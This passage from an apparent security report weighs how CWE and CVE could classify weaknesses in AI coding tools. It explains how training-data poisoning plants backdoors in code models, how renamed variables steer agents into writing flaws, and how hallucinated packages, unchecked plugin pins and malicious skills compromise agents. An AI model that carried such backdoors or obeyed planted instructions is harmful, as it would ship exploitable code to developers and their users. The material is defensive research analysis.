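An investigator deciding whether the vendor should act too would need the original request, the model and its settings, the code it produced, and any later edits. Finished code rarely preserves all of this. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) notes that human and AI-generated code are often interleaved. It describes how Copilot introduced a command injection risk in the hysteria2 project, which a later Copilot-assisted change removed. Both changes are attributed to Copilot, but the attribution doesn't show what the developer asked for or whether anyone reviewed the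 first change.

With those records, researchers could repeat the request many times on several tools. If one tool produced the unsafe query much more often than the rest, its vendor would have a specific problem to fix. The flaw might instead disappear when the request mentioned security, as a flaw did when Morkonda and colleagues asked watsonx to check the input to a system command. In that case, the developer could have prevented it, but the vendor could also have made the safer version the default. If the developer had asked for query parameters and the tool left them out, most of the fault would lie with the tool. If every tool made the mistake, and most human developers did too, the better remedy might be a database library that makes unsafe queries hard to write.

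The results would also help decide which CWE labels apply. The website should keep CWE-89 whatever the results. CWE-1426 would be justified for the assistant if its vendor had intended a check that was missing or didn't work. If the vendor intended no such check, a high failure rate is a good reason to choose another tool or press the vendor for a better one, but CWE has no entry for a product whose suggestions are merely worse than they could be.

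## Whether poisoned training data fits a weakness category

An assistant that writes the tennis club's unsafe surname search may have learned to do so from carelessly written public code or from examples an attacker planted for that purpose. Either way, the website has the same flaw, CWE-89 (SQL injection). But if an attacker planted the examples, the model also has a flaw, and none of the 17 entries in MITRE's April view of AI weaknesses describes it.

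### How planted examples change a code model

A model learns to write code by predicting the next token in a huge number of examples. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the tokens that came next more probable. This process does not check whether the examples are secure. If enough of them paste a visitor's text into a database query, the model becomes more likely to write queries that way.

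An attacker who wants to affect every user of the model can plant an unsafe pattern in many ordinary-looking programs. In a more selective attack, called a backdoor, the attacker pairs the pattern with a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and the model learns to produce the pattern mainly when the trigger appears.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes the unsafe query 15% of the time, and that a trigger raises this to 90%. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, the overall rate hardly moves:

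overall rate = (0.9999 × 15%) + (0.0001 × 90%) ≈ 15.01%

Poisoning training data differs from planting misleading text for an agent to read while working. A planted bug report can affect the model only while the report is part of its input, and the club can delete it. Poisoning changes the model's weights, so the effect reaches every user, and cleaning up the club's repository does not remove it. But the attacker has to get the material into the training data, perhaps long before anyone uses the model, and cannot be sure the effect will survive filtering and later training.

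### From code completion to 250 documents

Early poisoning experiments targeted tools that complete code as a developer types. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2024), a survey since extended to 102 studies, reviews this work. Schuster and colleagues added insecure code to the training data of two completion systems, one of them based on GPT-2, which made the systems more likely to suggest outdated encryption modes and weak security protocols. The researchers could also aim the attack at one developer or repository by tying the insecure suggestions to features of the target's files, and the systems stayed about as accurate elsewhere.

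A code scanner could find the insecure examples used in that attack before training. Aghakhani and colleagues tried two ways to avoid detection. In Covert, they hid the examples in comments and documentation, which are not normally executed. In TrojanPuzzle, they also left out a telltale part of the insecure code, and the model learned to fill it in from patterns in the other examples. Yan and colleagues objected that a company can train a model without the comments. Their attack, CodeBreaker, puts the insecure code in the working part of a program and uses GPT-4 to disguise it without changing what it does.

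So filtering out recognisable insecure code is not a complete defence. But these experiments mostly involved fine-tuning, in which researchers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They don't show how much material an attacker would need to plant among the billions of documents a company might use to train a model from scratch. Basic and Giaretta also excluded studies centred on agents, so their survey provides little information about tools that test their own work.

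*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For the study, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data.

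Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish. A model with the backdoor should write normally until it encounters the trigger. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 by the end of training for every size of model. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents were a minute share of the data:

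420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not noticeably weaken the attack. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

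These results are strong evidence that a larger training set does not protect a model by itself. They do not establish that 250 documents would make a coding assistant write unsafe queries. Teaching a model to write a plausible query with one particular flaw might take more examples than teaching it to produce gibberish, which is a cruder behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

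They also did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. Earlier evidence is inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors persisted through post-training, but their models had at most 7 billion parameters and were trained on less data than is usual for the larger sizes. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in large models, but they did not plant them during the first stage of training.

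Getting 250 documents into a training set seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set. That is well over a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

### Variable names that steer an agent without training

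In *NameTrap* (October 2026), Chang, Chen and colleagues got agents to write chosen weaknesses without touching any training data. They took Python files from popular GitHub projects, left gaps for an agent to fill, and renamed variables, functions and parameters. The existing code worked as before and contained no instructions. But the new names hinted, for example, that a piece of data was already trusted, and agents often followed these hints when writing the missing code.

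The experiments covered four weaknesses: command injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and unsafe deserialization. Six agents using the same model produced the intended weakness in about 23% to 56% of attempts, depending on the agent. The average was 31.1%, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones.

The results show that names can influence an agent, but 31.1% is not the chance of success with an arbitrary file, because the researchers selected the files. Each gap was at a place where a scanner had flagged the original code, so a mistake there was more likely. A file also qualified only if an agent had completed the unmodified version ten times without producing the weakness. The true rate could still be above zero, since a file with a 10% chance of a bad completion would pass this test 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The attackers then kept only renamed files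 that had already produced the weakness in a trial, an advantage that the random names may not have had. The researchers counted scanner reports and did not confirm that anyone could exploit the code.

Simple defences did little to stop the attack. Seven analysis tools found none of the intended weaknesses in the renamed files, which is unsurprising because the vulnerable code had not been written yet. A sentence telling the agent to avoid CWE vulnerabilities lowered the attack's average success rate only from 22.3% to 19.2% across 30 combinations of agent and model, and the rate rose in 15 of them. For command injection, files prepared with one model also worked at least once on another in 171 of 261 pairings, so an attacker need not know which model the victim uses.

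This attack never changes the model's weights, and the developer can end it by removing the file. It therefore differs from poisoned training data, although an analyst could easily confuse the two because Chang and colleagues call it "source-code poisoning". It also isn't prompt injection in the strict sense, because the names contain no instructions. Even a model that kept instructions and data perfectly separate would have to read the names to interpret the program. CWE-1427 therefore fits the attack badly, though ordinary entries such as CWE-78 describe the finished code well.

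The two attacks clearly differ in their data path, since the attacker's material goes from a repository into the model's input in NameTrap and from a dataset into the weights in training data poisoning. However, a developer may not be able to tell from the outside which path it took. Removing a suspicious file would stop a NameTrap attack, but it might also stop a backdoor by removing its trigger. Trying another model is not conclusive either. Gemma-4-31B produced the intended weakness in 75.0% of attempts in the agent OpenCode but only 11.8% in Codex. If changing the agent matters that much, a difference between two models could have many causes besides poisoning.

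### Three ways to classify a poisoned model

A poisoned model has no faulty line of code to correct, so its developer has to retrain it without the planted material or train it further on clean data, which may not remove the backdoor. MITRE defines a weakness broadly enough to include behaviour learned from data, but it is hard to decide whose mistake the entry should describe.

Poisoned training data can be seen as a weakness in the data pipeline, where the maker failed to control what went into training. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises developers to analyse, label and sanitise data, protect it from tampering, and validate the model again whenever new data or user feedback is added. Skipping these steps is a mistake the maker can fix, and CWE-345, which covers insufficient checks of data authenticity, is a reasonable label for it. CWE-494, Download of Code Without Integrity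 Check, looks similar but concerns code that a product downloads and runs, whereas a model normally learns from its examples without running them.

An integrity check can show that data has changed since somebody approved it, such as when an intruder alters a stored dataset. It would not detect 250 malicious documents that an attacker published on the open web, because the model maker's crawler would collect them exactly as the attacker wrote them.

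OWASP's *Development-time threats* separates data poisoning from tampering with a model in its maker's own systems and from the poisoning of a model that comes from a supplier. This distinction is useful because integrity checks are much better suited to protecting finished weights than to judging public text. However, the terms are not used consistently. Basic and Giaretta use "model poisoning" for the inclusion of harmful data during fine-tuning, which is data poisoning under OWASP's categories.

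To the vendor of a coding assistant, a poisoned model from another company is a malicious component with hidden behaviour. CWE-506, Embedded Malicious Code, covers products that contain malicious code. CWE-511, Logic/Time Bomb, fits more closely because it covers code that acts when a certain condition occurs, as a backdoor does when triggered. But both entries describe code, and an analyst would have to stretch the meaning of "code" to include model weights.

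CWE-829 has a similar limit. According to GCVE's *Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere*, it covers products that include "executable functionality" from a source outside their intended control. One of the 530 vulnerabilities listed there is a flaw in the code editor Cursor, which could run commands from a project's configuration file without separate approval from the user. In that case it is clear what ran. A backdoored model produces only text, which becomes a program if a developer or agent accepts it. (A model file that runs code as soon as somebody loads it is a different case, and CWE-502 already covers it.)

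Whether something counts as malicious code also depends on intent, which cannot be determined from a model's weights. If a model writes unsafe queries for one unusual library, an attacker may have planted unsafe examples in the training data, or the library's developers may have carelessly included them in the documentation.

A CVE record could identify a vulnerability in one model file by naming its particular set of weights, so that users could check whether they have the file and replace it. NVIDIA opposes CVE records for models except in this case, and the CVE rules on sabotaged products would allow such a record.

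Assigning a CVE number to a poisoned model works best when people download the model. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, customers may not know which weights they are using. Other developers may have fine-tuned the poisoned model, and the CVE record would not establish whether their versions still have the backdoor. The same web pages could also have poisoned several companies' models. A CVE number identifies a vulnerability but doesn't classify it, so the record would still need a description of the type of mistake.

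| Classification | Closest CWE entries | Who can act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness in the data pipeline | CWE-345 | The model's maker | The planted data may be exactly what its source published |
| Malicious component | CWE-506, CWE-511, CWE-829 | The tool's vendor, by rejecting or replacing the model | The entries describe code, and some require malice |
| Vulnerability in one model file | None settled | Users who can identify the file | Hosted and fine-tuned versions are hard to trace |

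The classifications can be used together. If an investigator found a backdoor in a downloadable model, a CVE record could name the file. CWE-345 would apply if the model's maker had omitted a practical check of the data's source, and the tennis club's website would still have CWE-89. If the maker had done every reasonable check, no existing CWE entry would fit the poisoning well.

Poisoning is therefore one of the strongest arguments for the separate-list view, because OWASP, ATLAS and NIST all have entries that name it directly. But CWE might still be able to cover it. CWE 5.0 can already record training as the stage where a weakness enters, and MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) describes a new "Overlaps" relationship between entries, which could connect an entry on poisoning with those on data authenticity and malicious code.

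### Laboratory attacks and attacks on real tools

All the attacks above were experiments. Souly and colleagues write that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planting the data to affecting a finished assistant. The NameTrap tests used real coding agents, but on files the researchers controlled. Neither study is evidence that anyone has poisoned a coding assistant in public use.

Published records are little help in finding a case of poisoned training data, since even the few advisories that Shifat and colleagues filed under poisoning mostly cite unsafe deserialization. An unsafe code suggestion is also weak evidence of poisoning, because models often write insecure code when nobody has attacked them. To confirm an attack, an investigator would have to find the planted documents in the training data and show that a model trained without them does not respond to the trigger. Usually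 only the model's maker could do this.

A lack of confirmed cases would also be weak evidence of safety, since a backdoor with a rare trigger could go unnoticed for years. Souly and colleagues point out one advantage for defenders, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned examples. But inspection may miss those examples, since Bouaziz and colleagues taught a model to respond to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data.

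The tennis club cannot inspect the model's weights or training data, but it can have the finished code checked, ideally by something other than the model that wrote it. Basic and Giaretta describe a study by Gong and colleagues in which advanced models fixed up to 60% of the insecure code written by other models, but did poorly at fixing their own code.

The most useful next experiment would combine the two lines of research. Researchers would plant varying numbers of unsafe queries in a code model's pretraining data, then give the model the post-training that a commercial assistant receives. They would ask the resulting agent to build complete websites, with and without the trigger, and attack those websites. They would also repeat each test several times, because a model's output varies, and test again whenever the weights change, as CIRCL's copy of CWE-1427 recommends.

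If the backdoor survived, the researchers could find out which label fits by trying different controls on the same data. If a check that a competent maker could reasonably run removed the planted examples, omitting it would be a mistake in the data pipeline, and CWE-345 or a more specific entry beneath it would be right. If no practical check found the examples, using that label would mean blaming the maker for something nobody could have prevented. MITRE would then do better to write a new entry for models with hidden behaviour, which would apply whether or not anyone could prove who had planted it.

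## Supply chain risk from packages, models, plugins and skills

Packages from outside a team can be unsafe, just as models can. The stranger who wrote the calendar package that the tennis club's agent added may have made an honest mistake, such as an unsafe database query (CWE-89), or may have hidden a program in the package that steals keys (CWE-506, Embedded Malicious Code). Or the original package may be sound, but the agent downloaded a tampered copy without checking it (CWE-494, Download of Code Without Integrity Check).

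All of these are supply chain risks because the term describes where a component came from, not what is wrong with it, which is why the advisories that Shifat and colleagues put in this category cited 37 different CWE entries. To choose a label, an analyst has to know how the component entered the system and what it did there.

### Package names that a model invented

Developers get most packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone can register an unused name. A language model may recommend a package that doesn't exist, because the name resembles those of real packages for similar jobs. An attacker who learns the name can register it and upload malicious code. The next developer or agent to follow the recommendation installs that code, which may run immediately with the developer's permissions.

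*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025), a USENIX Security paper, is the best-known measurement of how often models recommend packages that do not exist. Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and compared the recommended packages with lists of real ones. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

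The models invented 205,474 different package names, but they often produced the same ones when given the same prompt again. When the researchers reran a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names appeared in all ten repeats. This repetition helps an attacker, who could not otherwise easily guess which name a particular developer would receive. The attacker can put common programming questions to a model and register the names that keep coming back.

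These rates are probably too low in one respect, because the study would have counted a name as real if an attacker had already registered it. They are also old, and companies have since replaced the models. The study tested code that a model wrote in one go, whereas an agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can look for another. That protects the developer only until somebody registers the name and the installation succeeds.

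More recent reports describe cases instead of rates. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites skills that told agents to run npm packages that didn't exist. Attackers later registered the names. Tencent (2026) uses the term "ghost dependencies" for a wider risk in projects that agents write. An attacker can study which packages a particular model tends to choose in a given situation, then exploit a known flaw in one of them or plant malicious code. The package may be real, so checking that it exists would not help.

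The malicious package fits CWE-506. If an agent installed it without checking the name the model supplied, an analyst could describe the agent's flaw as a chain from CWE-1426 (unchecked AI output) to CWE-829 (including functionality from an untrusted source). CWE-494 fits badly because the attacker's upload is the genuine package of that name, so its checksum would match.

### Model files that run code

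Many programs save a trained model with pickle, Python's standard way of storing objects in a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which can include function calls, so a malicious file can run code while the model is being loaded.

The usual label, CWE-502, applies to the software that loads the file. CVE-2025-32434 is an example from PyTorch, a framework for building and running models. The flaw affected a loading mode meant to accept only weights, so it exposed even developers who had chosen the cautious option.

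A model whose weights are in a safer format can still be dangerous, because it usually comes with other files, such as a configuration file that describes its structure. Pluto Security found a critical flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular library for running models, in which one configuration setting could lead to code execution outside any sandbox (CVE-2026-4372). CWE-94 (code injection) or CWE-829 seems to fit this flaw better than CWE-502, since the attacker did not need to hide anything in a stored object. Filing every malicious model under CWE-502 would, in cases like this, direct developers to the weights instead of the configuration file.

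### Plugin4Shell and the pin that nobody checked

A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists a download location, often a Git repository, for each agent plugin. To keep a plugin from changing after review, the catalogue can pin it to a commit, an exact snapshot of the code identified by a 40-character string called a hash.

On September 17, 2026, the security company Air Security disclosed a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, that defeated these pins in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the agents asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked what they had received. A Git branch, which is a line of development that can change at any time, can have a name that looks like a commit hash. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could use such a name to substitute other code, and the agent would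 still report a clean installation. Gemini CLI had a variant of the same problem.

The attacker has to control the repository, perhaps by stealing a maintainer's account or taking over an abandoned project. This limits the attack, but pins are supposed to guard against that situation. Air Security calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026), one additional line of code can fix the problem by comparing the downloaded commit with the pin and stopping if they differ.

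The vendors had known since June, but they responded very differently:

| Agent | Vendor's response | Patch status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix to the researchers on June 17 | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI listed the new check in its public change log | Fixed in version 0.146.0; Air Security verified it on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix by September 21 | No fix reported |
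| Gemini CLI | Google said on August 4 that it would not patch a product it was retiring | No fix planned; Google had moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

Copilot's status is the least certain. Digital Matters checked on September 27 and found no relevant change, and the release notes from November 26 to 28 in Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) list no such change. A fix could have been released between those dates, or left out of the notes, as Anthropic's was. The nine notes for Anthropic's version 2.1.179 cover matters such as scrolling and dropped connections, so a team that used them to decide whether to update would have had no reason to hurry.

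The flaw had no CVE record as of September 18, though one would have helped, and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. The lack of a record is hard to reconcile with the CVE rules, because GitHub's documentation explicitly guarantees that changes to a branch don't affect a pinned Copilot plugin, and the flaw violated that guarantee.

CWE-494 fits this flaw well because the agents installed downloaded code without checking it. An analyst could add CWE-706 (Use of Incorrectly-Resolved Name or Reference) as the start of a chain, because Git resolved the pinned name to something else. Together, the two entries describe the flaw better than "supply chain risk" does, and they point directly to the missing comparison.

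Even a working version pin protects only the users who have one. Red Hat (2026) warns that reinstalling an unpinned Claude Code plug-in fetches whatever is on the repository's main branch at that moment, and that every component runs with all the user's permissions. The product offered no check here, so none failed.

### Skills, settings and a specification with gaps

Plugins often include skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. When an agent starts, it adds the name and description of every installed skill to the model's system prompt. If a request seems relevant to a skill, the model receives that skill's full instructions. The model may then call a script, but it receives only the script's output, not its code.

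Li and colleagues, whose taxonomy first appeared in April 2026, describe what the user approves by installing a skill. Let A be everything the agent is able to do, and D the actions that the skill declares. The user thinks they have approved D, but the skill gets A. The difference is what the user has granted unknowingly:

unseen permission = A \ D

A user might expect a skill that converts images to read a picture and save a copy. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL showed that such a skill could also download and run ransomware, because the user's approval allowed both actions. The approval also persists when the author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, edits the skill.

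The taxonomy has 19 scenarios in seven categories: supply chain compromise, consent abuse, prompt injection, code execution, data theft, persistence and spread between agents. Each scenario also has an origin. The CWE labels in this table are suggestions and do not come from the paper.

| Origin | Scenarios | Example | Likely CWE entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skills specification | 7 | An edited skill keeps the approval that its earlier version received | CWE-494 if the new version contains code |
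| Choices left to each product | 6 | A skill changes the agent's settings so that dangerous commands need no approval | CWE-15 (external control of a setting) |
| The way people distribute skills | 6 | A malicious skill has nearly the same name as a popular one | CWE-506 for the skill; CWE-1357 (untrustworthy component) for a product that relies on it |

CVE-2025-59536, in Claude Code, is the paper's main example of a defect in one product. A malicious repository could include settings that ran commands when the agent started, before the user had decided whether to trust it. A related flaw let the repository approve its own connections to outside tools. The CVE has a CVSS score of 8.7, and Anthropic fixed the problem in version 1.0.111. CWE-829 fits it well, and also fits the similar flaw in how Cursor handles project settings.

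Li and colleagues classify this as an implementation defect because the specification does not define how an agent should decide which settings to trust. A product that asked the user first would still comply with the specification, so one vendor could fix the flaw alone. (The same applies to CVE-2026-21852, which let a repository redirect the agent's traffic.) This flaw is an odd example, though, because the paper requires its incidents to involve skills specifically, and the attacker here needs only a repository.

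The same kind of mistake can still appear in other products. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-45033* describes a flaw in GitHub's Copilot CLI before version 1.0.43, which could run commands from the settings of a second Git repository hidden inside the project. Vendors do not always regard a missing trust prompt as a defect. Phoenix Security reports that Claude Code deliberately skips its trust prompt in non-interactive mode, which companies use for automated jobs. This is understandable because nobody is there to answer, but those jobs lack the protection that the fix for CVE-2025-59536 restored for interactive users.

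Some risks come from the specification itself, so a product can follow every rule and still be exposed. For example, skill authors can list the tools that a skill may use, but the specification does not require products to enforce the list. Claude Code takes the list into account, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it. A company might review a skill in Claude Code and then run it in an agent built with the SDK, relying on a limit that no longer applies. Neither product violates the specification, and fixing one would not fix the several dozen others that use the format.

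This distinction is useful, but it doesn't determine who has to act. Li and colleagues attribute all three data-theft scenarios to the choices of individual products, yet conclude that stopping them requires a new specification, because a monitoring program can't recognise improper access unless skills have to declare what they need. By contrast, the risk from malicious instructions in a web page that a skill retrieves comes from the specification, but vendors can reduce it without waiting for a new version.

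The existing systems can cover flaws in a specification if people choose to use them that way. In 2023, a single CVE record, CVE-2023-44487, covered a flaw in HTTP/2, a protocol much of the web relies on, and many vendors released their own fixes. A record for the skills format could work the same way. CWE-862 (missing authorization) might describe a product that lets a skill exceed its declared limits, but somebody would first have to decide that those limits are binding.

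Reviewing a skill's files may not establish that the skill is safe. In June 2026, Air Security published a skill whose files were harmless but referred agents to a documentation page that the researchers controlled and could change after the review. The skill passed every scanner they tried and gave them control of more than 26,000 agents. Even a working pin would not have helped, because the skill's files never changed. In a survey of 142,836 skills, the same group found that 17,822 (12.5%) referred to outside instructions that could change in this way.

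### Two scanners that became the threat

In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy and KICS, two security scanners for developers. Many teams run such scanners automatically every time they build software, on machines that hold passwords and keys for later steps. Phoenix Security's *TeamPCP’s Five-Day Siege* traces the attacks to one stolen token and reports that the exposure lasted about 12 hours for Trivy, from the evening of March 19, and just under four hours for KICS on March 23.

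Trivy's maintainers removed the malicious files and restored the project's tags, the labels that mark each version. They also made releases immutable, so nobody could later change a version's contents. Phoenix Security advised users to pin the scanners to verified commits and replace every secret their build machines could have reached during those hours.

CWE-506 fits the altered scanners. Analysts have used it for sabotage before, including in the CVE record for the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a common compression library. But a customer would also need to know which copies of the scanners were malicious. CVE records normally identify affected software by version, which is less reliable if an attacker can move a version's tag to different code. Two companies could have requested the same version of a scanner on the same day, one before the attack and one during it, and only the second would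 have had to replace its keys.

How well a malicious component can be cleaned up depends on how people received it. When JetBrains, which makes code editors, found 15 "compromised tools" in its plugin marketplace in June 2026, it disabled them remotely. Skills can't be disabled this way, because a skill is a folder of files and the format has no way to recall it. In a July 2026 campaign that Li and colleagues describe, a malicious skill had been installed more than 1.7 million times. The hosting platforms removed it within 12 hours of being told, but copies remained on other sites and on users' machines.

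### Whether a record should state a component's origin

CWE's existing labels are good enough for mistakes in the tools that fetch, load and run components. OpenAI's developers could see that Codex should compare two hashes without knowing who might attack a plugin. The labels are much less informative about sabotage. CWE-506 applies whether the author was malicious from the start, somebody stole a maintainer's account or an attacker registered an invented name, although different people have to respond in each case.

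| Case | Useful CWE label | What a statement of origin would add |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package name | CWE-506 for the package | Which model produced the name, so that its other users can check their projects |
| Model file that runs code | CWE-502 for the loader | Little, since the loader needs the same repair whoever made the file |
| Plugin4Shell | CWE-494 for the agent | Little, unless somebody has used the flaw to replace a real plugin |
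| Edited skill | CWE-506 if it contains malicious code | Who changed it, and which version the user had approved |
| Trivy and KICS | CWE-506 | How the attackers got in, and during which hours downloads were unsafe |

Sabotaged components therefore justify a separate field, but it should be optional in other cases. A field that only recorded "supply chain" would be as uninformative as OWASP's category of that name. It would be more useful to record where the product obtained the component, who controlled that source, and how and when the attacker gained influence over it. In the data-path view, these facts describe the start of the route.

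An analyst can already put all this in a CVE record's free-text description, which works for a person reading a single record. But a company with thousands of packages relies on software to compare records with its inventory, and that software can't reliably extract a four-hour window from a paragraph. Investigators may also get the origin wrong at first, or not know it for weeks, so the field would need an "unknown" option and a date for each revision.

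The more serious limitation is that many malicious components never get a CVE record. CNAs can decide that sabotage doesn't qualify for one, and a marketplace may just delete the component. Li and colleagues describe a campaign on ClawHub, a marketplace for skills, where investigators linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 publisher accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. A separate vulnerability record for each skill would add little to a list of the accounts, files and dates. Marketplaces could publish such a list in the same format as the proposed field, and the tennis club's agent could then check its installed skills against it, including any no longer on the marketplace.

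## How AI development tools leak secrets

A malicious skill or package can steal the tennis club's database password, but the password can also leak without an attack. The coding agent might write it into the website's code, or the developer might paste it into a prompt while asking for help. "Secret leakage" describes the result whether or not there was an attack, so the developer can't tell from the name what to fix.

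CWE has an entry for that result, CWE-200 (Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor). But in *CWE-200* (version 4.20 of the list), MITRE discourages analysts from using the entry for real vulnerabilities, because a loss of confidentiality is the effect of a mistake, not the mistake itself. In 2022, MITRE counted more than 400 other entries for mistakes that could have the same effect. In version 5.0, MITRE changed the entry's description and relationships to other entries.

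When Morkonda and colleagues tested coding tools, most of the flaws they filed under CWE-200 (Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor) came from leaving debug mode on. Filing those flaws under CWE-489 (Active Debug Code) would have made it clear which setting needed changing.

### A key in the source code

Suppose the club's site sends booking confirmations through an outside email service, and the agent writes the service's key directly into the code. Anyone who can read the code can send email from the club's account. This flaw is labeled CWE-798 (Use of Hard-coded Credentials), which covers both the credentials a product uses to log in elsewhere and those it checks when somebody logs in.

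MITRE's *CWE-798*, updated for version 5.0, permits the label but calls for careful review first, because narrower entries exist for passwords (CWE-259) and cryptographic keys (CWE-321). The club's database password would belong under CWE-259. The email key is an access token, so CWE-798 is specific enough.

Moving the key to a separate configuration file is only a partial fix, since somebody may publish that file too. MITRE suggests environment variables, which the operating system passes to a program when it starts, or a secrets manager, which stores keys centrally. Environment variables offer weaker protection when a developer uses a coding agent, because the agent can often read them with the developer's permissions.

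Documentation can also contribute to leaks. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for MCP, the protocol that connects models to tools. At least 2,117 of them worked when the company found them. Several popular setup guides show the key inside the configuration file, so a developer or agent who follows them will put it there.

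### Whether AI-assisted commits leak more

GitGuardian, which sells software that detects leaked secrets, found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. But commits grew by 42.7%, to 1.94 billion, so secrets per commit fell by about 6% (1.34 ÷ 1.427 ≈ 0.94). Leaked keys for AI services rose by 81%, to about 1.28 million. That rise mostly reflects how many people now have such keys, and is weak evidence about whether AI tools wrote the code.

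In the company's best-known comparison, 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, versus 1.5% of all commits. The headline of SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) extends this to AI assistants in general, but the comparison covers only Claude Code.

The 3.2% is also hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's monthly figures. The rate for Claude Code peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for human-only commits. A yearly average can't be higher than the highest month. It should in fact be well below it, because about 2.16 million of the year's 7.76 million Claude Code commits came in December. Even if every other month had matched August, the average would have been:

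(2.16 × 13 + 5.60 × 31) ÷ 7.76 ≈ 26 per 1,000, or 2.6%

GitGuardian may have counted the yearly and monthly figures differently. It describes the 1.5% as the share of commits that contain a secret, but dividing 28.65 million secrets by 1.94 billion commits also gives about 1.5%. If the company calculated the figure that way, a commit with ten secrets was counted ten times.

Commit size probably explains much of the gap. From April onward, Claude Code commits had about twice as many lines as others. In August they had 2.4 times as many secrets, which would be only about 1.2 times as many per line. GitGuardian gives conflicting accounts of later months, saying both that commit sizes evened out by the end of the year and that Claude Code commits remained larger.

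The comparison groups are also uncertain. GitGuardian recognises a Claude Code commit by the credit the tool adds, so a commit counts as human if the developer deletes the credit. The number of such commits rose from 22 in January to over two million in December, so the users changed as well. GitGuardian links the lower leak rate to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but the rate had peaked before then, and newer users may have had different habits.

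These figures are fair evidence that Claude Code commits leaked more secrets in mid-2025 and that the difference had gone by December. They don't show that the model wrote the keys. As GitGuardian points out, the developer controls the commit and may have supplied the key or ignored a warning.

### Secrets that a model has memorised

Public code contains many published keys, and a model trained on it may repeat one. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of exact passages of training data from GPT-2, an early language model, including some that appeared in only one document. Two years later, Huang and colleagues removed credentials from public code files and asked GitHub Copilot and Amazon CodeWhisperer to fill the gaps. Most of the key-like strings the tools produced did not match the removed credentials, but some were exact copies, and two credentials still worked.

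Companies have since replaced these models, so the experiments don't measure how often current tools leak keys. They do show that a model can memorise a working key and reveal it, and that a string in the right format may be made up. Only the service that issues the keys, or somebody who tries the string, can tell whether it is real.

Old keys remain a danger because people often don't cancel them. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. An attacker could therefore use a key that a model learned years ago, even if the key's owner has since deleted the file that contained it.

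No CWE entry fits this well. The nearest may be CWE-212 (Improper Removal of Sensitive Information Before Storage or Transfer), if the model's maker could have removed recognisable keys from the training data. MITRE's entry for CWE-201 (Insertion of Sensitive Information Into Sent Data) lists that mistake as a possible cause. CWE-201 would describe the product showing the key to a stranger. CWE-1426, on unchecked AI output, could apply if the vendor had meant to filter out keys, but MITRE discourages its use.

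### Prompts, logs and session files

When a developer pastes a password into a prompt, the tool normally sends it to the model's provider. The tool is working as its maker intended, so there is no flaw to label. CWE-212 would fit if the vendor had promised to remove passwords before sending prompts and the filter failed.

The right label is less clear when an agent opens a settings file on its own and sends the contents to the provider. MITRE allows CWE-201 to be used for real vulnerabilities, but the entry applies only if the recipient should not have the data. The vendor may think its provider is entitled to everything in the project, while the club disagrees. CWE-213 (Exposure of Sensitive Information Due to Incompatible Policies) is a promising label for that disagreement.

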